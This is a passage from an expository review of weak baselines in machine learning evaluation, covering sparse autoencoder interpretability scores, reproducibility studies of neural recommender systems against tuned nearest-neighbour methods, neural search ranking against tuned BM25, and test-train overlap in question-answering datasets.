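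The soft-frozen result is still relevant to ordinary SAEs. In one normal training run, the SAE explained 80% of the variance after 5% of its training, when most of its directions had hardly moved, and 86% at the end. Korznikov and colleagues hypothesize that the encoder learns to select useful combinations from many nearly random directions. If they are right, a high score can be good evidence about when a feature is active but poor evidence that the network uses the feature's direction, which matters to anyone who uses a direction to change a model's behaviour.

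### A test with known features

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from features they had chosen. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and built each activation from about 20 of them. They trained four types of SAE on these activations, giving each the correct dictionary size and number of active features, and measured how close each true direction was to the nearest one in the dictionary.

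When all features were equally common, three of the four types of sparse autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One of them, BatchTopK, had a direction with a cosine similarity above 0.8 to only 3 of the 3,200 features. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9% of them. TopK allows a fixed number of active features for every activation, and Korznikov and colleagues think this strict limit leaves less room for wrong solutions.

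In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four types explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

The second result is less surprising given the feature frequencies that Korznikov and colleagues chose. The most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity, so an SAE that finds only those can already explain much of the variance. More than half of the features occur in fewer than one in a thousand activations, so an SAE gains almost nothing by learning them. The equal-frequency test is stronger evidence that good reconstruction can come from the wrong features, because no small group of common features can explain its result.

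It is harder to say how much this tells us about real SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues argue that their test is easier than the real case, since real features are correlated and theirs are independent. But their test also has about three times as many active features per dimension as the SAEs for Gemma (20 in 100, compared with 160 in 2,304). On another artificial benchmark, with correlated features, TopK again came closest to the true features. Its advantage did not carry over to real activations, where frozen versions of TopK also performed almost as well as the trained one.

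### How large a difference has to be

The comparison of 0.87 with 0.90 also depends on how much these scores vary for reasons unrelated to the SAE. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* measured this on Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B by varying the source of the texts, the random draw of example passages, the model that writes the labels, the wording of the labels and the type of SAE.

The type of SAE accounted for the least variance in most cases. For simulator scores on Pythia, the draw accounted for 50% of the variance, the source of the texts for 38% and the type of SAE for 2%. For detection, the source accounted for 60% and the type of SAE for 1%. The largest share for the type of SAE was 15%, for detection on Apertus. In one extreme case, five draws led to nearly identical labels for the same feature, but its simulator score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73.

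These percentages describe the scores of individual features, and some of that noise averages out over a few hundred features. For a comparison between methods, it is more useful to know how much the average moves. The study reports averages for five draws on Pythia, from which we can estimate a threshold. If s is the standard deviation of the average across draws, and each of two methods is scored on one draw, then

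smallest meaningful difference ≈ 2 · √2 · s

| Score | Lowest average | Highest average | s | Smallest meaningful difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | −0.12 | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.68 |
| Purity | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| Detection | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.007 | 0.02 |
| Fuzzing | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.004 | 0.01 |

Purity measures whether a feature's strongest activations fall on texts that match its label. The thresholds are rough because they come from five draws on one small model. Averaging over several draws lowers them. With five draws per method, the threshold for simulator scores would be about 0.3.

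The simulator scores changed more between draws than expected. Independent random choices for 239 features should shift the average by only about 0.02, so something shared by all the features in a run, such as the test passages, probably changed too. If so, scoring both methods in the same run would remove part of the noise.

The small thresholds for detection and fuzzing do not show that these scores are reliable. Fuzzing averages have little room to vary because they are close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Individual detection scores are unstable, and the ten best features on one draw were among the ten best on another about as often as expected by chance. Comparisons between papers need a wider margin because average detection scores on Pythia ranged from 0.655 to 0.688 depending on the source of the texts. With this variation included, the same calculation gives a threshold of about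 0.04.

The interpretability test by Korznikov and colleagues resembles detection, but it reports accuracy on a different mix of texts. The 0.03 gap between the trained SAE and the best baseline comes from a single run and is too close to these thresholds to show whether training helped. The frozen encoder fell much further short. About 70% of its features scored 0.7 or less, while the trained SAE averaged 0.90, and a different draw or text source could not plausibly close that gap.

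## Neural recommender systems, against tuned nearest-neighbour methods

Studies of explainers have mostly used baselines in their simplest form, such as copying the label of the single nearest feature. Research on recommender systems shows how much careful tuning can strengthen such baselines. When researchers tuned old nearest-neighbour and linear methods and compared them with recent neural networks, the old methods usually did as well or better.

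### Recommending from similar items

A recommender system ranks items, such as films, that a user may like. In the standard task, *top-n recommendation*, it uses records of which users have watched which films to produce a short list for each user. To test it, researchers hide part of each user's history and check how often the hidden films appear on the list.

Item-based nearest neighbours, or ItemKNN, recommends films that share viewers with the ones the user has already watched. The similarity of films i and j is

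sᵢⱼ = (rᵢ · rⱼ) / (‖rᵢ‖ ‖rⱼ‖ + h)

Here rᵢ has one entry per user, 1 if that user watched film i and 0 if not. The top of the fraction therefore counts the users who watched both films, and ‖rᵢ‖ is the square root of the number who watched film i. Take four invented users:

| User | Alien | Blade Runner | Casablanca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cleo | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Dan | 1 | 0 | 0 |

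Dan has watched only *Alien*, which shares two viewers with *Blade Runner*. With h = 0, the two films' similarity is 2 / √(3 × 2), or about 0.82. *Alien* and *Casablanca* share only Ben, so their similarity is 1 / √(3 × 2), or about 0.41. Dan's list therefore starts with *Blade Runner*. For a user who has watched several films, the method adds up the similarities, counting only each film's k nearest neighbours.

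The *shrink term* h lowers similarities that are based on few viewers and so could be coincidences. If one person is the only viewer of two obscure films, the films' similarity is the maximum of 1 when h is 0. With h = 10 it falls to 1/11, or 0.09, while two films with the same 1,000 viewers keep a similarity of 0.99. Tuning the method means trying different values of k and h on a *validation set*, which is data kept out of both training and the final test.

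### From seven reproducible methods to twelve

Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, searched the proceedings of four major conferences from 2015 to 2018 and found 18 papers that proposed a deep-learning method for top-n recommendation. They tested only papers with working code from the original authors and at least one available dataset. When something was missing, they wrote to the authors and waited 30 days. Seven of the 18 met these conditions.

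For each of the seven, they kept the original data, measures and best reported settings, and added simple baselines. They tuned each baseline by trying 35 combinations of settings, with k between 5 and 800 and h between 0 and 1,000. An automatic search chose each new combination based on the results so far.

Six of the seven neural methods often lost to a simple baseline. The exception, Mult-VAE, compresses a user's history and then reconstructs it. It beat the best simple baseline by 10% to 20% but did not consistently beat SLIM, a linear model from 2011.

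Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2021), in *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, extended the study to two more conferences. They found 26 relevant papers and could run 12 of them. This time they tried 50 combinations of settings per baseline, and the whole project involved training 41,000 models and used 253 days of computing time. Nearest-neighbour and similarly simple methods outperformed eight of the 12 neural methods. Adding linear models and other older learning methods to the baselines raised the number to 11. Mult-VAE was again the exception, but on only one of its two datasets.

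Three of the 11 methods counted as outperformed lost on three of four datasets but won on the fourth. One of them, Deep Matrix Factorization, had a hit rate of 78% on Amazon film data, compared with 74% for the best baseline. These results refute the claim of a general advance over older methods, but the neural methods may still be better for some kinds of data. Nobody knows how the methods in the 14 papers without a reproducible set-up would have done.

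### One method in detail

*Neural Collaborative Filtering* (2017) was one of the most influential of the 12 papers. It builds on *matrix factorization*, which learns a vector p for each user and a vector q for each item, and predicts the user's interest in the item from their inner product, p · q. The paper replaces this fixed formula with a neural network, which can in principle learn any way of combining the two vectors. Its best version, NeuMF, adds the network's output to a weighted inner product.

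The test hides each user's last item and mixes it with 100 random items, and the method then ranks all 101. A hit means the hidden item is among the first ten, so random guessing succeeds 9.9% of the time (10/101). The table uses this rate as the floor for the baseline share. The last baseline, a tuned version of matrix factorization, comes from *Neural Collaborative Filtering vs. Matrix Factorization Revisited* (Rendle, Krichene and colleagues, 2020). The other results come from the study of 12 methods.

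| Method | MovieLens, hit rate (%) | Baseline share | Pinterest, hit rate (%) | Baseline share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular items | 45.3 | 0.58 | 27.4 | 0.22 |
| ItemKNN | 66.3 | 0.92 | 87.7 | 1.00 |
| SLIM | 71.6 | 1.01 | 86.8 | 0.99 |
| Matrix factorization | 72.9 | 1.03 | 89.0 | 1.02 |
| NeuMF | 70.9 | – | 87.8 | – |

On the MovieLens film ratings, NeuMF clearly beats ItemKNN but not SLIM or matrix factorization. On Pinterest, it ties with ItemKNN, though ItemKNN ranks the hidden item first slightly more often (29.0% of the time, against 28.0% for NeuMF). NeuMF also took four hours to train on MovieLens, while SLIM took four minutes on the same machine.

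"Neural Collaborative Filtering" (2017) reported that NeuMF beat every baseline on both datasets. It tested ItemKNN with different values of k but without a shrink term. It also chose the number of training rounds using the test data, which favours NeuMF. After the first study came out, NeuMF's developers sent Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues new settings for the model. These improved its results slightly but did not change the conclusion.

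The 2017 paper also included a form of matrix factorization, which scored much worse than the version that Rendle and colleagues tuned. The two models are almost the same, except that the 2017 version multiplies each term of the inner product by a learned weight. Training normally penalises long vectors to keep the model from memorising its data. With unpenalised weights, training can divide every vector by 10 and multiply the weights by 100. The predictions stay the same, but the penalty falls to a hundredth and no longer prevents memorisation, so this seemingly harmless addition can make the baseline much worse.

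Rendle and colleagues also tested the argument that a neural network must do at least as well as an inner product because it can approximate one. In simulations, a network needed many parameters and a lot of training data to learn the inner product accurately, so being able to represent a simple rule doesn't guarantee that a network will learn it from limited data.

### How far old baselines can rise

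The earlier study *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines* by Rendle, Zhang and Koren (2019) measured the effect of tuning over a longer period. Its subject is a different task, predicting the ratings that users give to films, on a MovieLens dataset of 10 million ratings. The measure is the root mean square error (RMSE), where lower is better:

RMSE = √(average of (predicted rating − true rating)²)

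Over five years, papers at leading conferences had reported a steady fall in error on this benchmark, from 0.7815 to 0.7634. They had also reported an error of 0.8197 for Bayesian matrix factorization, one of the older methods used for comparison. When Rendle and colleagues set that method up carefully, its error fell to 0.7633, marginally better than the best new method. This reduction of 0.056 was about three times the improvement that the new methods had made in five years. Adding refinements known for almost a decade, such as taking the date of a rating into account, lowered the error further, to 0.7485.

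The usual signs of a reliable experiment had not revealed the problem. The data were public, the procedure was simple, and many papers reported statistically significant improvements. One reported a standard deviation of only 0.0004 for Bayesian matrix factorization. But that figure measures how much results vary within one set-up, so it cannot show that the set-up is poor. Searching over settings may not help either if the search covers the wrong range or omits a step an expert would take for granted.

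The Netflix Prize, a public contest that ended in 2009, avoided this problem. Contestants kept improving plain matrix factorization, and its error on one of the contest's test sets fell from 0.9094 in 2007 to 0.8985. That drop of about 0.011 is large for the contest, where the leading entry improved by only about 0.010 between the 2007 and 2008 progress prizes. Contestants got credit for a low error whatever method they used, whereas researchers have trouble publishing a good result from an old method.

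### Why the weak comparisons went unnoticed

Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues regard the poor tuning of baselines as their most striking finding. Researchers put a lot of effort into their own method but ran the others with default settings, or with settings from earlier papers that used different data. Some tried to make the comparison fair by giving every method vectors of the same length, often 64 numbers. But the best length differs between methods, and matrix factorization can benefit from vectors with thousands of entries, so using the same length for all of them puts some baselines at a disadvantage.

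Weak methods then became baselines for later ones. Collaborative Deep Learning, an early neural method, recommended scientific articles using their text and users' reading histories. On one dataset, its top 50 recommendations included 5.8% of the articles held out for testing. A successor was presented as progress and did raise this to 8.1%, but a nearest-neighbour method that also used the text reached 18.6%. *Neural Collaborative Filtering* also became a baseline for most of the later neural methods in the study.

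Researchers could also choose their own tests, which makes it easier to find one on which a new method wins. The 12 papers used 18 datasets between them and scored lists of 1 to 300 items. If a researcher checks ten independent measures at the 5% significance level and reports only the significant ones, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Accuracy measures tend to rise and fall together, so the true figure is probably lower, but still well above 5%.

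Some datasets could not support the conclusions drawn from them. On data from Epinions, a product review site, recommending the ten most popular items to everyone had a hit rate of 66%, compared with 50% for a neural method called CMN. The CMN paper had not included this baseline. CMN did beat the personalised baselines on this dataset, probably because it favours popular items.

Researchers also made errors in handling the test data. In several cases, their code showed that they had used the test set to choose the number of training rounds, or had reported the best score from any round. SpectralCF, a graph-based method, was published with its own division of MovieLens into training and test data, on which it found 50% more of the hidden items than the best baseline. But the popularity of items differed so much between the two parts that a random division could hardly have produced them.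 On new random divisions, SpectralCF found 18.4% of the hidden items, slightly less than the 18.5% found by recommending the most popular items.

Outsiders could rarely discover such problems, because 14 of the 26 papers came without usable code and data. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues asked their authors for help and got no reply in ten cases. Even the papers with working code left out the code for their baselines unless it was already public, so nobody could check how well the baselines had been tuned.

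### Proposed remedies and their uptake

Researchers disagree on who should run the baselines. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues want authors to include methods from several families, tune all of them for each dataset and publish all their code. Rendle, Zhang and Koren think authors should run fewer baselines themselves, because a newcomer to a method is likely to set it up badly. They prefer standard benchmarks on which a community keeps improving the old methods, as in the Netflix Prize, and some reward for that work. The two proposals are compatible, but the second requires a change in what conferences will publish.

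The main recommender conference, RecSys, and the search conference SIGIR now have tracks for reproducibility papers. *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems* (2026) reviews the 51 papers that RecSys accepted for its track between 2020 and 2025. These papers have made research more transparent and better documented, but they mostly keep to established experimental conventions. Many also extend the original experiments instead of strictly repeating them. The survey concludes that the track has done more to consolidate existing practice than to challenge it.

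Shared toolkits such as RecBole, LensKit and Elliot provide ready-made methods and test procedures, but Benigni, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach (2025) report in *Diffusion Recommender Models and the Illusion of Progress* that most published research still uses none of them. Toolkits can also introduce weak baselines. Benigni and colleagues cite an analysis of six third-party versions of GRU4Rec, a well-known neural recommender. Many lacked features of the original, and some scored far lower as a result.

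Code sharing has improved more clearly. Benigni and colleagues report that 90% of the papers in a recent study of recommenders built on graph neural networks shared code for at least the proposed method. Shared code makes a new method easier to rerun but does not show whether the baselines were any good.

### The same pattern in 2025 and 2026

Newer kinds of neural recommender have given similar results. Shehzad, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach (2025), in *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models*, examined methods that try to infer why a user is browsing, for example to buy a gift or to pass the time. They found 13 recent papers in leading conferences and journals and could run the code of five, or 38%, close to the 39% in the 2019 study.

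Each of the five did worse than at least one tuned traditional method. The table shows results for two of the five on the datasets they share. *Recall* is the fraction of a user's hidden items that appear among the first 20 recommendations. In the last row, the list of most popular items serves as the floor.

| Method | Gowalla, recall | Amazon Book, recall | Tmall, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular items | 0.025 | 0.009 | 0.010 |
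| ItemKNN | 0.235 | 0.152 | 0.110 |
| DCCF, from 2023 | 0.189 | 0.092 | 0.064 |
| BIGCF, from 2024 | 0.206 | 0.099 | 0.075 |
| Baseline share of ItemKNN against BIGCF | 1.16 | 1.59 | 1.54 |

The 2024 method improves on the 2023 one, but both perform well below ItemKNN, which dates from 2001. The papers on the two newer methods used 12 and 15 baselines, but having that many did not prevent misleading comparisons. Both papers fixed important settings at the same small value for every method.

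Problems with test data also persisted. In the music dataset supplied for KGIN, another of the five methods, training and test data overlapped for 17,290 of 23,566 users. On a fashion dataset, KGIN took about 33 hours to train and found fewer hidden items than ItemKNN, which needed less than three minutes.

Benigni and colleagues did the same for *diffusion models*, which generate images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Diffusion recommenders treat a user's history as a noisy record of their true interests and try to remove the noise. The researchers tested four such methods from SIGIR 2023 and 2024 against 18 baselines, with up to 50 combinations of settings for each. For every new method, at least one existing baseline performed as well or better, and in several cases a nearest-neighbour method did.

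They also ran each diffusion method ten times, and one method's results varied by up to 18% between runs. The original papers each reported a single number with no estimate of this variation. The published version of the study, by Benigni and Ferrari Dacrema (2026), covers nine methods. Only 25% of the reported results were fully reproducible, and simpler baselines, when tuned, consistently exceeded the scores in the original papers.

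Benigni and colleagues suspect that diffusion models do not suit the task. These models are good at producing many different plausible outputs, but the standard test rewards one nearly fixed list per user. The methods they examined restrict the randomness so heavily that little of the models' generative ability remains.

*Eval4DiRec* (2026) provides a shared test framework for these recommenders, with public code and data, but it is too recent to have changed how researchers test new methods.

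The problem has therefore persisted, at least in the areas researchers have checked. One small group of collaborators did most of these checks and chose the areas. Rendle and colleagues at Google reached similar conclusions independently, so the results are unlikely to reflect one group's way of running experiments.

### The case for neural recommenders

The baselines were freshly tuned, while the neural methods mostly ran with the settings from their original papers. With equal tuning, some of the neural methods might have won. Benigni and colleagues accept this and do not claim that a diffusion recommender can never be competitive. But the original authors had chosen those settings for the same datasets, and since they claimed an advance, it was up to them to show that their methods beat a well-tuned alternative.

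Neural methods may also need more data than these tests provide. The Netflix Prize used 100 million ratings, yet by 2019 many researchers were working with a few hundred thousand, partly because their methods were too slow to handle more. Mult-VAE's clear win came on one of the largest datasets in the study of 12 methods, which fits this explanation. But on the larger Netflix dataset, SLIM was slightly ahead on the measure the researchers had tuned both methods for.

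Neural networks can combine different kinds of data, so side information, such as an article's text or a film's genre, should give them an advantage, but the evidence is mixed. On one dataset, Collaborative Deep Learning was far better than every baseline when the training data had only one article per user, so its use of text may help most when there is almost no behaviour to learn from. With ten articles per user, the nearest-neighbour method that used the same text was better. KGIN and another method also used side information, and both performed worse than ItemKNN, which did not use any.

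Shehzad and colleagues note that companies have reported using complex neural models successfully for years. They also cite a study in which some graph-based neural methods beat traditional ones even after extensive tuning. The results of Rendle and colleagues also do not count against deep learning in general. Many of the best neural networks for language and images use an inner product in their last step. A recommender can likewise use a deep network to produce the vectors p and q, then compare them with an inner product. This is practical for large services because fast search methods can find the items with the largest inner product.

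The industrial successes and the academic results may not conflict. Academic tests measure how well a method predicts what users did in the past, and several studies have found that higher accuracy on such tests does not reliably lead to recommendations that users like better. A company could therefore have good reasons to prefer a neural model that scores below ItemKNN on MovieLens.

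## Search ranking and question answering, against tuned keyword search and lookup

Search researchers found weak baselines in their field a decade before the recommender studies, but their warning changed little. As late as 2018, most neural networks for ranking documents added almost nothing to well-tuned keyword search. Then a new kind of language model clearly beat keyword search on the same tests, and a prominent critic of neural ranking withdrew the criticism.

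### Keyword ranking and query expansion

The standard keyword method is BM25, which dates from 1994. Lin, Nogueira and Yates (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking*, call it the starting point of many ranking systems in research and industry. A document's score is the sum of one contribution for each query word it contains:

contribution = log( (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5) ) × f · (k + 1) / ( f + k · (1 − b + b · length / average length) )

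N is the number of documents in the collection, n is how many of them contain the word, and f is how often the word occurs in this document. A match counts for more if the word is rare in the collection and frequent in the document. Each repetition adds less than the one before, and repetitions count for less in a long document. The settings k and b control these last two effects.

In an invented collection of 1,000 documents, "stolen" appears in 10 and "painting" in 200. The first factor is about 4.5 for "stolen" and 1.4 for "painting". With k = 1 and a document of average length, the second factor is 1 for one occurrence and 1.8 for nine, and it never reaches 2. For the query "stolen painting", a document with one occurrence of each word scores 5.9, while a document with nine occurrences of "painting" and none of "stolen" scores only 2.5.

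BM25 can't match different words with the same meaning. In an example from Lin and colleagues, a search for "tragic love story" misses a text about "star-crossed lovers". *Query expansion* reduces this problem. The search engine runs the query, treats the top results as relevant, adds some of their typical words to the query, and searches again. If the top results for "stolen painting" often mention a "heist", the second search also finds documents that contain "heist" but not "stolen" or "painting". A common version, RM3, has three main settings: the number of documents to take words from, the number of words to add, and the weight of the original query.

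### A decade of results on shared tests

A *test collection* consists of documents, queries, and human judgments of which documents are relevant to each query. The best-known collections come from TREC, an annual evaluation run by a US government institute. One of them, Robust04, has about 528,000 news articles and 249 queries. Nobody can judge every article for every query, so assessors judge the top results of the participating systems, and all other documents count as irrelevant.

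Researchers usually score a ranking by its *average precision* (AP). At the position of each relevant document, they compute the fraction of results up to and including that position that are relevant, then average these fractions. If a query has two relevant documents, ranked 1st and 4th, the fractions are 1/1 and 2/4, so the AP is 0.75. They then average AP over all queries.

In *Relative Significance is Insufficient* (2009), Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues collected the scores from 108 papers that had used TREC collections, drawn from two leading conferences between 1998 and 2008. Many of the papers claimed significant improvements, but scores on the standard search task showed no upward trend. Only three papers beat the best automatic system from the original TREC evaluation, even though the later systems had the benefit of hindsight.

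The baselines explain how so many improvements could produce no overall progress. A paper's final score depended more on the score of its baseline than on its year of publication. Terrier, a free search system released in 2005, scored 0.248 on one collection using BM25 and query expansion, and only four results published after its release were better.

Scores did rise on one web search task, and "no progress" may be too harsh even for the standard task. Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues (2016), in *Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines*, point out that the record-setting TREC systems often used long descriptions of what the user wanted, while many later papers used queries of a few words. They therefore compared short-query results only with the best short-query system. On each collection they re-examined, several papers beat that system, and on two collections most did. But they agree that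 many of the baselines were weak.

### Additivity

A gain is *additive* if it survives when researchers add the new method to a baseline that is already strong:

additive gain = score of (strong baseline + new method) − score of strong baseline

Suppose plain keyword search scores 0.25, and a new ranker scores 0.28 because it has learned that "artwork" and "painting" are related. Keyword search with query expansion scores 0.30. Combining the ranker with query expansion might raise the score to 0.33 if they find different documents. If they find the same ones, the score stays at 0.30 and the ranker's gain over plain keyword search has no practical use.

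Kharazmi and colleagues tested this with six methods for making search results more varied, which they applied to 71 systems from TREC. A significant gain on a weak system poorly predicted a gain on a strong one, and some methods made strong systems worse. Testing on several weak systems helped only a little, by reducing the chance that a method would significantly harm a strong one. They conclude that researchers have to compare a new method with the best existing one.

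### Neural rankers on top of a strong baseline

*The Neural Hype and Comparisons Against Weak Baselines* (Lin, December 2018) applied this standard to two new papers on neural ranking. Lin tuned BM25 with RM3 on Robust04, using each paper's split of the queries into training and test sets. For BM25 alone, Lin tried 760 combinations of k and b.

In the first paper, the best neural model had an AP of 0.2971 and tuned keyword search had 0.2973. In the second, the best neural model scored 0.272 and tuned keyword search scored up to 0.2991. With a floor of 0, the baseline shares are 1.00 and 1.10. The second paper's own keyword baselines, which it described as very strong, scored only 0.238 and 0.250.

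Programs described as implementations of BM25 can differ in many small ways, such as how they split text into words. Lin thinks tuning effort matters more, and that researchers have little reason to tune a baseline well, since a better baseline only makes their own method look less impressive.

Lin chose the two papers as examples, so they can't show how common the problem was. For *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"* (2019), Yang, Lu and colleagues, including Lin, therefore collected the AP scores of 109 papers that had used Robust04. In a third of the papers, the baseline was worse than the median system from the 2004 evaluation. In 60%, the best result was below BM25 with RM3 at its default settings. The highest score, 0.3686, came from a 2009 paper that combined several non-neural rankings.

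They then tested additivity by adding five neural rankers to tuned keyword search:

final score = α · (neural score) + (1 − α) · (keyword score)

They chose the weight α on separate validation queries. If a ranker contributes nothing, α can fall to 0 and leave the keyword ranking unchanged.

| Ranking method | AP |
|---|---|
| BM25 + RM3 | 0.3033 |
| + DSSM | 0.3026 |
| + CDSSM | 0.2995 |
| + KNRM | 0.3036 |
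| + DUET | 0.3051 |
| + DRMM | 0.3152 |

Only DRMM made a statistically significant difference (p = 0.0032), and the result holds after correcting for the five rankers tested. DRMM's original paper reported a gain of 0.024 over BM25, from 0.255 to 0.279. Here it gained 0.012, so roughly half of the published gain was additive, although the two experiments used different code.

DRMM is also the ranker closest to keyword search, because it mainly summarises how closely the document's words match each query word. The others rely more on comparing meanings, and Yang and colleagues suggest that the TREC judgments alone provided too little data to learn how to do this. All five rankers came from one software toolkit, so faulty implementations could explain the results, but Lin and colleagues report that another study reached the same conclusion with more rankers and different code.

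### BERT and the recantation

In October 2018, Google released BERT, a language model that learns by filling in missing words in a large amount of ordinary text. To rank search results, researchers train it further on queries and passages with relevance judgments. It then reads a query and a passage together and outputs a relevance score.

In January 2019, Nogueira and Cho tested BERT on MS MARCO, which uses real questions from Bing. Each question is scored by *reciprocal rank*, which is 1 if the first relevant passage is at the top of the list, 1/2 if it is second, and so on, or 0 if it is not in the top ten. The average was 0.165 for Microsoft's BM25 baseline, 0.281 for the best system before BERT, and 0.359 for BERT. With a floor of 0, the baseline share of BM25 is 0.46. A better implementation of BM25 scored 0.186, which raises the share only to 0.52, so the weak baseline explains little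 of BERT's lead.

MS MARCO has far more training data than Robust04, so this result alone did not answer Lin's criticism. Lin and colleagues answered it in a later experiment on Robust04, where they added BERT-type rankers to a keyword baseline with the same score as the one in the DRMM test. The measure is nDCG over the top 20 results, which gives more weight to higher positions.

| Added to BM25 + RM3 | nDCG | Gain | Baseline share, floor of 0 |
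|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.4514 | – | – |
| DRMM | 0.4718 | 0.0204 | 0.96 |
| BERT | 0.5260 | 0.0746 | 0.86 |
| ELECTRA, a variant of BERT | 0.5479 | 0.0965 | 0.82 |

BERT's additive gain is almost four times that of DRMM. All three rankers learned relevance from the Robust04 judgments, so BERT's advantage probably comes from its earlier training on ordinary text. This advance is less clear from the baseline shares. Keyword search still reaches 82% of ELECTRA's score, and a reader who saw only that number might conclude little had changed.

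Another experiment tested whether BERT finds relevant text that keyword search cannot. Akkalyoncu Yilmaz deleted every sentence that contained a query word, then used BERT to score the documents by their remaining sentences. The AP on Robust04 was still 0.3101, compared with 0.2903 for BM25 with RM3. For the query "international art crime", BERT's top sentence in one relevant document shared no word with the query and was about armed robbers who took 21 Renaissance paintings from a gallery in Zurich.

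Lin withdrew the criticism in *The neural hype, justified!* (2021), published in the December 2019 issue of the newsletter that had carried the original article. The abstract begins with a promise to "publicly recant my heretical beliefs". According to 欅 (Keyaki, 2022), in *5分で分かる!?有名論文ナナメ読み* ("Famous papers skimmed in five minutes"), Lin acknowledged that BERT and related models had brought large, real improvements, and thanked Google for releasing the code and the trained models.

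The recantation does not vindicate the earlier neural rankers, four of which still failed to improve on tuned keyword search. The strong baseline revealed the difference between them and BERT, since both would have looked like progress against the weak baselines of 2018.

### Where keyword search held up

BERT's lead depended on its training data. Akkalyoncu Yilmaz and colleagues trained it on web passages from MS MARCO, on tweets, or on both, and tested it on three collections of news articles. They used the news judgments only to set the weights for combining BERT's scores with those of BM25. The table gives the AP using BERT's scores for the two best sentences of each document.

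| Method | Robust04 | Core17 | Core18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 + RM3 | 0.2903 | 0.2823 | 0.3135 |
| BERT, trained on web passages | 0.3028 | 0.2817 | 0.3121 |
| BERT, trained on tweets | 0.3435 | 0.3137 | 0.3421 |
| BERT, trained on web passages, then tweets | 0.3697 | 0.3323 | 0.3496 |

After training on web passages alone, BERT had a small lead over keyword search on one collection and none on the other two. Training on tweets worked better, even though tweets are much less like news articles. This is likely because BERT scores single sentences in this system, and these are closer in length to tweets than to web passages. When Akkalyoncu Yilmaz cut the web passages to the length of a typical sentence, the AP on Robust04 rose to 0.3300. Keyword search therefore stayed competitive partly because the training passages were too long, and not only because they came from a different domain.

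Older methods also did well on ClueWeb09b, a collection of 50 million web pages. With short queries, the best of three BERT rankers had an nDCG of 0.293. A method that learns how to weight hand-made features, typically including BM25 scores, reached 0.295, and plain keyword search reached 0.268. BERT clearly outperformed both only after additional training on data from Bing, which raised its score to 0.333.

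Keyword search also remained part of the neural systems. Keyaki reproduces a comparison in which BERT took 100 to 1,000 times as long per query as BM25. As of 2021, most systems therefore used keyword search to select perhaps 1,000 candidates and a BERT-type model only to reorder them. A relevant document that shares no words with the query may never reach the model. Another approach is to store a vector for each document and retrieve the documents whose vectors are nearest to the query's, which makes nearest-neighbour search part of the neural method.

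### Shared tests as a remedy

Test collections were supposed to prevent the problem that Armstrong and colleagues found, but they didn't, partly because researchers adapted them. The 108 papers used 83 collections, made by splitting or combining 11 original ones, so few results were directly comparable. Even a shared test helps only if authors and reviewers know the best score on it. The 109 papers in the later survey all used Robust04, and many still had weak baselines.

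Armstrong and colleagues therefore built evaluatIR.org, a public database where researchers could compare their results with earlier ones. They also wanted researchers to test each new technique on several collections and on top of several search systems. The main obstacle they foresaw was that papers using the database would risk rejection, because few new methods could compete with the established systems. Lin proposed that researchers build on the same open-source search software, so that a strong baseline would take only a few commands to run.

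Bauer, Carterette and colleagues (2023) propose in *Frontiers of Information Access Experimentation for Research and Education* that reviewers judge a paper's hypotheses and experimental plan without seeing the results. An author would then lose nothing by choosing a strong baseline.

Shared collections also have drawbacks. If researchers try enough methods on the same 249 queries, some will score well by luck. TREC limits this risk for participants, who get one attempt at new queries and can submit only a few runs. Old collections can also underrate new methods, because a relevant document that no earlier system had found counts as irrelevant. The judgments for Robust04 include documents that people found by searching by hand, which reduces this bias.

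### Looking up the answers to old questions

A shared test can also mislead if its questions resemble the training data. In *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020) examined three popular sets of factual questions. The creators of these sets had divided the questions at random and left no exact duplicates, but had not removed rewordings. One test question is "who plays max voice in a goofy movie", and a training question is "who does max voice in a goofy movie".

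Lewis and colleagues searched for repeated answers automatically. To find repeated questions, three annotators compared 1,000 test questions from each set with training questions that had similar answers.

| Dataset | Question also in training data, reworded | Answer also in training data |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 33.6% | 71.7% |
| Natural Questions | 32.5% | 63.6% |
| WebQuestions | 27.5% | 57.9% |

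They then built a nearest-neighbour baseline that finds the most similar training question and returns its answer. One version measures similarity by shared words, giving rarer words more weight, much as BM25 does. The other, though still simple, compares vectors from a trained neural network. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on Natural Questions. BART and T5 answer from memory, while FID first retrieves passages from Wikipedia.

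| Method | All questions | Repeated question | New question, repeated answer | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour, shared words | 22.2 | 56.8 | 4.1 | 0.0 |
| Nearest neighbour, vectors | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |
| BART | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| T5, 11 billion parameters | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| FID | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |

With a floor of 0, the vector lookup's baseline share is 1.01 against BART, 0.73 against T5 and 0.52 against FID. All the models date from 2020 or earlier, so these scores are out of date, but the method of analysis is still useful.

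The overall scores don't show how differently the models work. Repeated questions make up about a third of the test and account for roughly 22 of BART's 26.5 points. BART is almost always wrong on questions with new answers, so it learned little more than a lookup could provide. FID is barely better than the lookup on repeated questions, with a baseline share of 0.97. But it correctly answers a third of the questions with new answers, where the lookup scores 0 because it can only return stored answers.

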